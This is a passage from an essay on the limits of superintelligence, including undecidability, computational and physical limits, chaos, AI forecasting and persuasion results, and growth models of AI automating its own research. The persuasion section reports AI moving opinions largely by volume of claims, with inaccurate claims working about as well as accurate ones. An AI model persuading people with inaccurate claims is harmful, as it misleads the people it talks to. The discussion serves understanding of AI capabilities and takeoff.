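apart from some small terms. E stands for an average over questions and answers. The first term is the penalty used to train language models, so it is low when the system performs well. *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when given the question.

Anyone with a completely faithful explanation of the system can calculate its probabilities and use them to write the correct answer in a code that gives likely answers short names. An answer with probability *q* needs about −log₂ *q* bits. Together, the explanation and the coded answer form a program that produces the answer from the question, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

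The limit is mild for a single question. If the correct answer takes 10,000 bits to specify even when one knows the question, an explanation of a system that always answers correctly must be at least 10,000 bits long. That is only about 1,250 characters, less than a page. The limit becomes severe when one explanation has to cover many different questions. If a million such answers had nothing in common, the explanation would need ten billion bits, more than anyone could realistically read.

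Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain the parts of a system's behavior that matter for a particular purpose. Such partial explanations can still be useful. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands without predicting the movement of every atom in it. The theorem is also about explaining the system, not its discoveries, which may be far simpler. Physicists can teach general relativity to students in a year, although nobody can explain how Einstein's brain produced it.

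### When is checking enough?

Checking can replace understanding when people know exactly what they are asking and have a sound way to test the answer. The Riemann proof meets both conditions. Even if people could never understand Claude's chains of theta lifts, the proof would be just as certain, because those chains appear only inside the argument. The conclusion is about the zeros of a function that mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century.

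The conclusion itself might contain concepts that people couldn't grasp. For example, a machine might invent a new kind of object and a new property, then prove in Lean that every object of that kind has the property. People could confirm that the proof was valid without understanding what it proved. They could still benefit from the theory by asking for consequences in familiar terms, such as a faster algorithm or a new fact about primes, and checking those.

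Outside mathematics, tests cover only the cases that someone has tried. Doctors began using general anesthetics in the 1840s, long before anyone had a good account of how the drugs work, because they could see that patients fell asleep and woke up again. But a trial can't establish what a drug will do in patients unlike the ones in the trial. People normally use some understanding of the mechanism to judge when earlier results will still apply. A machine could make that judgment too, but someone would then have to check it.

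People also need understanding to decide what to test for. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but nobody can yet state as precisely what would make a new AI system trustworthy or a law fair, so a checker can't test for either.

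## What limits would bind any mind, however capable?

Some limits apply to both people and machines. A question can be stated exactly and have a definite answer, yet there may be no method for finding the answer. Other questions have a method that would take longer than the universe will last, and others depend on measurements more precise than physics allows.

### Questions that no method can settle

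Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to tell which will happen, for any program and any input. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can always do this. The proof supposes that one can and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a program *H* takes the text of any program, along with any input, and always correctly reports "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use *H* to build another program, *D*. Given the text of a program *P*, *D* runs *H* to find out what *P* would do with its own text as input, then does the opposite. If *H* reports "stops", *D* runs forever. If *H* reports "runs forever", *D* stops.
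3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* reports that *D* stops, *D* runs forever, and if *H* reports that *D* runs forever, *D* stops.
4. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

The proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so more of either wouldn't help. People could escape this limit only if human thought did something that no program can do. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is right, no physical process does. Lucas and Penrose tried to use Gödel's theorem to show that human thought does, but they failed.

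Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds a counting argument. Every method has a finite description, so one could put all possible methods in a numbered list. There are too many functions for any such list, so most functions have no method for computing them. Unlimited time and arbitrarily advanced machines would not change this.

No single method can judge every program, but a particular program may still be easy to judge. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one will never stop, because the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995 established that there are no counterexamples. Fox uses the same reasoning to dispute a 2021 argument that the halting problem makes it impossible to guarantee control of a superintelligent machine, since people might build a machine that they can check even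 if nobody can check every possible one.

The Busy Beaver function gives some idea of how far a machine could surpass people within this limit. Mathematicians proved its fifth value in 2024. They have also designed a Turing machine with fewer than 750 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Anyone who relies on those axioms will therefore be unable to prove the function's values beyond some point between 5 and 750 states. A more capable mind might adopt stronger axioms, but it would need a reason to trust them.

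### Problems that take too long

One method that always works in chess is to examine every possible continuation. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an *n*-by-*n* board with extra pieces. They proved that the time needed to work out who should win from a given position grows faster than any fixed power of *n* for every possible method, including ones nobody has invented.

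Faster computers help little when the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with its size. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second can solve problems up to size 84 in a year. One a million times as fast can reach only size 104. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that for some problems the number of steps grows even faster than exponentially.

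These results describe the hardest cases, and the cases people care about are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of locations is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 locations on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. A good approximation may also be enough.

Some problems are too hard even to approximate well. In one, the goal is to meet as many conditions as possible on a long list, where each condition is met if at least one of three true-or-false choices goes a certain way. Tossing a coin for every choice meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that reliably doing even slightly better is NP-hard, even when some set of choices would meet every condition. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as almost all experts believe, a superintelligence could do hardly any better than coin tossing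 on the hardest large lists.

### Distance and heat

A thinking machine is a physical object, so its parts can't exchange signals faster than light. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and a chip running at 3 billion cycles a second completes more than 100 million cycles in that time. A mind as large as the Earth could hold an enormous amount of knowledge, but its distant parts would have to work mostly on their own.

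Energy imposes another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. How close the brain comes to the limit depends on what one counts as a step:

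| What counts as a step | Bits erased per second | Minimum power | Brain's power compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output of each neuron, at 10 bits a second | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 billionths of a watt | About 8 billion times |
| Each signal between neurons, assuming 10¹⁵ a second and one bit each | 10¹⁵ | 3 millionths of a watt | About 7 million times |
| The 10¹⁷ operations a second in the estimate for simulating a brain, assuming 100 bits each | 10¹⁹ | 0.03 watts | About 700 times |

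These figures are very rough, and some of the brain's energy goes to keeping its cells alive. But by every estimate the brain uses at least hundreds of times the minimum energy, so Landauer's limit leaves plenty of room for more efficient minds. A machine could also lower the limit by running colder, or avoid it by using reversible steps that don't erase bits.

The limit restricts brute-force search much more. Trying every 256-bit encryption key takes 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and erasing just one bit per attempt at body temperature would use as much energy as nearly three trillion suns emit in their lifetimes. A capable mind would have to find a shortcut, and some ciphers may not have one.

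Room for more computation doesn't guarantee room for more intelligence. Walsh writes that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess".

### Why better measurements add so little time

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer Laplace with chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Although exact knowledge of such a system might allow exact prediction, a mind that knows it only approximately can't predict it even roughly for long.

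If an error doubles in every period of length *D*, then a forecast stays useful for a time

*t* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*),

where *e* is the error in the first measurement and *E* is the largest error one can accept. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day and that the forecast becomes useless once it is off by 10 degrees:

| Error in the first measurement | How long the forecast is useful |
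|---|---|
| 0.01 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.00001 degrees | 20 days |
| 0.00000001 degrees | 30 days |

If errors double every day, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds the same 10 days to a forecast, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰. The real atmosphere is harder to predict, since errors in its smallest eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Heninger and Johnson report that after about 10 days, weather simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

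Quantum mechanics also rules out perfect measurements. If an uncertainty the size of an atom doubled every second, it would grow to a meter in about 33 seconds.

The time errors take to double varies enormously from one system to another. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors in them take more than 3 million years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A superintelligence would gain little from trying to forecast eclipses, which people already predict almost perfectly, or the weather on a particular day next year, which nobody can predict.

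The statistics of events may be predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a certain day next July, but the usual number of rainy days is easy to look up. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

A mind could steer many systems whose distant future it couldn't predict, by measuring and reacting quickly. Someone balancing a broom on one palm can't say which way it will be leaning ten seconds from now, but can keep it upright by watching it and correcting.

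### How much room is there above the best people?

Heninger and Johnson write that a task can leave little room to surpass people if it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no one can do it well. Chess turned out to be neither. When computers first beat the best players in the 1990s, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, computers can now give the best players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, so the best people were at least that far from perfect play.

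The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is unusual. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that many real-world tasks contain so much unavoidable uncertainty that trained people are already close to the limit of possible performance. They made two testable predictions: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

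### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median.

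For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The right-hand column below converts each average into an equivalent probability. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

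| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability when the professionals say 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The best individuals were still people, but their lead was shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

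Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on August 20 the following year. AI systems finished that contest first and second, according to the news agency AFP.

A tie doesn't necessarily mean the machines have matched human judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the top systems there may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the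 answer, but if a system only copies the market, its score doesn't show how accurate forecasts can get.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far. But we would also expect a tie if the bots were about to pull far ahead, since they would have to pass the human level first. The two sides disagree about whether the bots will pull far ahead.

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that AI will probably become only slightly superhuman at forecasting, because most events are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A 2010 study coauthored by Daniel Reeves supports this view, finding that prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on movie earnings.

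Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues try to keep their games unpredictable, for example with salary caps that even out the teams. World events are easier to forecast. The two can be compared by Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Markets improved on that 0.25 by 0.04 in sports, while Metaculus professionals improved on it by 0.13 on their questions. The professionals' remaining error was about 0.12, and no forecaster could ever remove all of it.

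Alexander gives about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best people, but the gains he expects seem modest. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to something that will happen. From three rough comparisons, including the one with chess, he estimates that the best possible forecaster would on average say 54 to 62 percent. Several of his inputs are guesses. If he is about right, the ceiling is above the human level but much closer to it than to perfect foresight.

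### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion gives much less support for a low ceiling. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the position again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

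| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the topics and did 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
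| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, the highest estimate for any individual was 4 points below the AI's.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. So the AI surpassed people here by saying more, and there is no sign that it chose its words better than the best debaters did.

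In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans detectably affected a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

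The experiments show that text can be more persuasive than what trained people write. They don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving away a few pence hardly counts as that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the pair's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That claim is too strong for forecasting, and whether it holds for persuasion depends on how broadly one reads the prediction.

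Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have responded publicly to the 2026 results. They had already written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact. A failed prediction therefore wouldn't refute the thesis, but a successful one would do little to support it either.

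A commenter on their blog, AI Snake Oil, suggests that the ceiling may also be low because people notice when someone is working against their goals, and adapt. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain may make people too unpredictable for a superintelligence to control precisely. Both arguments could be right about controlling an individual over a long period, but the AI in these experiments moved average opinion without having to predict what any particular person would do.

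### Why would the ceiling be at the human level?

Every skill has a ceiling, if only because no one can play better than perfectly or predict more than the evidence allows. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but also little reason to think the limit must be far above it. That is a fair starting point for a skill nobody has measured, but in the skills measured so far, the distance to the ceiling varies. People are at the ceiling in tic-tac-toe, well below it in chess, and may be fairly close to it in forecasting.

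When people do a task almost as well as any mind could, some feature of the task usually explains why, such as a tiny number of possible moves or errors that double every day. Without such a feature, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit fell exactly where human ability stops. Human brains evolved to their present size under pressures such as the difficulty of childbirth and the need for food, which have nothing to do with how well any mind could prove theorems or design experiments.

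## What does this imply for the later stages of an intelligence explosion?

If the ceiling for most skills is above the human level, an intelligence explosion has room to continue past that level. Its speed would depend on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists have a standard growth model for comparing these two rates.

### The growth model

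Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work, for example by running twice as many copies of an equally capable model. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where *c* is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort yields half the percentage gain once *A* has quadrupled.

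For most of the history of AI, *R* grew because companies and universities hired more people. Once AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* also doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate of growth:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β).

Progress therefore speeds up only if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily, *r* is the number of times *A* doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

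Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | The same | 1.07 times |
| Time for *A* to grow a thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Time for *A* to grow a millionfold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |

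With an *r* just below 1, software would still become a million times as efficient in 21 years, though each doubling would take longer than the last. The columns also differ little at first, so it would be hard to tell them apart after only a few doublings.

When *r* is 1.2, the formula implies that *A* becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model of population growth, which implied that the number of people would become infinite in 2026. Instead, population growth slowed, and there are now a little over 8 billion people.

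### Chalmers's step to systems far beyond humans

Chalmers reasoned about generations of machines instead of rates of growth. His argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. People will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, say by 10 percent.
2. By the proportionality thesis, that machine can build one that exceeds it by at least the same percentage, and so can each of its successors.
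3. Absent defeaters, such as a disaster or a ban, the machines will use this ability.
4. Therefore, after enough generations, there will be a machine far more intelligent than any human.

Gains of 10 percent per generation compound to a thousandfold increase in 73 generations. If each generation takes the same amount of time, this growth is exponential, as in the model when *r* is 1. The conclusion doesn't follow if the gains shrink quickly enough, as in Chalmers's own example, where they halve each time.

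Chalmers adds that people must build the first machine by an extendible method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having a child produces a human mind, but it doesn't teach the parents how to make a better one. Copying a brain might have the same drawback. Developers have improved the methods behind language models many times, so those methods have been extendible so far.

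It is also unclear what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would mean. Thorstad considers the claim that machine intelligence doubled every two years for fifty years, growing by a factor of 33 million, and asks what notion of intelligence could make this true. The growth model avoids part of this problem because efficiency has a definite meaning. But a millionfold gain in efficiency could just mean a million times as many copies of the same mind, and the model doesn't specify what those copies could discover.

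### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas run out. He compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research, but by the 2000s they got less than one.

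The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. They found similar declines in research productivity in many other fields. Across the whole US economy, it has halved about every 13 years.

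These figures show that β is greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. In the case of chips, two-year doublings from 1971 to 2014 add up to about 21, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings. That implies an *r* of roughly 5, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The same calculation for the US economy as a whole gives an *r* of only about a third. So the decline is real nearly everywhere, but in some fields it is slow enough for growth to accelerate if the product could do the research. (Chips could not. Most of the extra effort came from people and factories.)

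The evidence for AI software is thinner. Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, estimated in 2025 that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a best guess of about 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software. Forethought gave about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

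A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a slowdown and a very fast explosion, so the best guess of 1.2 can't support much confidence either way. Thorstad argues that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He is right that a few years of fast progress would not be enough, because growth would have to stay fast while *A* rises by many factors of ten. But the growth model makes the claim less extraordinary than it sounds. If λ is 0.6, growth accelerates if β is slightly below 0.6 and slows if β is slightly above it, and no general principle makes one of these much more likely than the other.

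### What changes when machines supply the ideas?

In the early stage, AI does the kind of research people already do, so estimates of *r* from human research are a reasonable guide. In the later stage, these estimates may no longer apply, because λ and β depend on who is doing the research.

AI agents can share knowledge much faster than people can, which would raise λ, but identical copies of a model tend to have the same blind spots, which would lower it. If β were 0.7, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 would turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

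Past data on β likewise measure how hard each new idea was *for people* to find. Machines might find ideas that people could not, as a new kind of net might bring up fish from Thorstad's pond that no rod could reach. Something similar happened in mathematics in 2026, when machines helped resolve about a third of the most-discussed open problems in six months. But METR found that Stockfish was improving no faster that year than before, although AI was available to work on it. Machines may also exhaust the ideas that only they can reach, and if they find ideas faster, they use up the easy ones faster.

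Self-improving programs have a discouraging history. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes the "bootstrap fallacy", skeptics' name for the idea that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Their best evidence was AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that looked for new concepts and rules. Both worked well at first and then stalled. Hall also presents an argument that this must always happen. A system learns quickly only if it has a strong inductive bias, but a strong bias restricts what it can learn, so a fast learner soon reaches its limit.

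Hall found the example of science more convincing. Every individual scientist has biases and a limited memory, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions and shows no sign of an upper limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine that matches a human scientist, they can build a community of such machines. This is a good reply to the claim that all self-improvement must stall, but it doesn't show that the improvement would be fast. The scientific community took centuries to get this far and needed a steady supply of new people and measurements.

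The later stage would also remove the bottleneck of human review, which slows the early stage. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of work and 10 days of human review. If AI does the work 100 times as fast and people review at their usual speed, the project takes 10.9 days, only about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast work would make the project only ten times as fast. Progress could get much faster than that only if people reviewed less or machines did the reviewing too.

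### Can intelligence grow apart from its environment?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the original ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of the essay and gives responses from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the idea of self-improving AI.

Chollet mainly argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system, so nobody can increase it indefinitely in a "brain in jar". A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities. He also cites the theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concludes that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems.

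Yudkowsky replies that some methods are nevertheless much more general than others in the world we actually live in. Suppose someone has to predict a biased coin. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance does perfectly if that is the coin's bias and badly otherwise. A better rule, which goes back to the eighteenth century, gives heads a chance of

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the answer is about 67 percent. This rule soon learns any bias, though it never notices that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. No method could learn from a coin that followed no pattern, but this hardly matters in a world full of patterns. Human intelligence evolved on Earth and still worked on the Moon.

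He answers the point about culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that also learned only by self-play. A talented person who had to reinvent Go strategy alone could not beat a professional, but AlphaGo Zero far surpassed every human player in three days. Children may need human culture because humans evolved with it already present, but a machine designed by engineers might not need it.

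Yudkowsky's replies show that depending on an environment doesn't limit a mind to human-level intelligence. But AlphaGo Zero needed only a simulated board game to learn from, and Chollet's argument still has some force when a machine must learn from real-world processes that it can't speed up.

### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI researchers need computing power as well as ideas, because they have to train models to find out which ideas work. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

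software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays fixed, and ten times as fast if computing power also grows tenfold. When the number of chips is fixed, the exponent on labor reduces λ, and therefore *r*. An *r* of 1.2 from a period when labor and computing power grew together would fall to about 0.66 if only labor kept growing. On this formula, *r* would have to start above about 1.8 for software alone to cause an explosion.

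The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a model that once took 1,000 chips to train takes only 500, researchers can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. This could reverse most of the reduction in *r*. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so testing them may take as many chips as before. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments and make fewer mistakes. Nobody knows how large these effects are at the scale of a fully automated laboratory, which is one reason estimates of *r* are so uncertain.

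Outside software, waiting slows progress more than a shortage of chips does. For example, better software would have done little to shorten the years of testing that the drug rentosertib needed. An explosion in AI software could therefore be far along before medicine sped up nearly as much.

### From software to chips to factories

Forethought describes three feedback loops that could follow one another. They differ mostly in how long each cycle takes:

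| Loop | What AI improves | What slows each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Training runs, which take days to months |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Manufacturing and testing each design |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through automated factories, robots and power plants | Construction, mining and energy |

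The software feedback loop could start first because a company can install a better program on chips it already owns. If that loop slowed down, AI might still design better chips, and then build far more of them. So a shortage of computing power that stops a software explosion might only delay it until the other loops start. Those loops would also involve many companies and countries, whereas a software explosion could happen inside a single firm.

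All of these loops are far from physical limits, according to Forethought. It estimated that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI takes over the research. With better chips and vastly more of them, total effective computing could grow by a factor of 10²⁰ to 10³⁰. The chip portion of this estimate has some basis in physics, such as Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit. The software portion is much closer to guesswork, because nobody has a theory of the most efficient possible learning method. The human brain shows that learning can take much less energy than it does in today's AI, but the minimum is unknown.

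A distant limit also doesn't guarantee smooth growth. According to *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, a summary of their report, Genewein and colleagues expect a cascade of separate breakthroughs instead of one explosive leap. Progress could then stall for years between breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues do not rule out a runaway acceleration, however.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

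The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They then compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier rate, using an index that combines many benchmarks:

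| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, where AI progress is fastest.

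Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its analysis of bottlenecks. The public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace, but the scores of unreleased models make that less likely.

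If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
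2. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. A year of faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas, so the figure today may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's employees have informally reported a similar figure of about 12. Cotra stresses that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company, which is different from having a team of ten. She writes that if the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

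Kwa (2026) instead starts from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If that code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. By the formula above, tripling the speed of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labor if research computing power stays on its old trend, but only three times as much if that computing power triples too. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a cause, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips if AI had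 not made them more useful. But the contribution from extra chips matters for forecasting, because companies can't triple their chips every year for long.

Other causes are also possible. In April, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, a method people invented in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

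### Why did Google report no speed-up?

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reached the opposite conclusion about Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

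The company's account soon changed. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He also linked this approach to the lab's faster pace of releases (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

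These statements are less contradictory than they seem. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more effort each year to keep its progress steady, so AI could be contributing a great deal without visibly speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. A measured index is still better evidence than an executive's remark, especially when rivals are claiming the same achievement.

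Even a clear doubling at every lab would be weak evidence about *r*. When AI first takes over part of the research, effort jumps and progress speeds up whether *r* is above or below 1, and the two cases differ in what happens next. The evidence so far covers the early stage, when people still choose most of the questions and the number of chips is still growing. It doesn't show whether progress would sustain itself once those inputs stopped growing.

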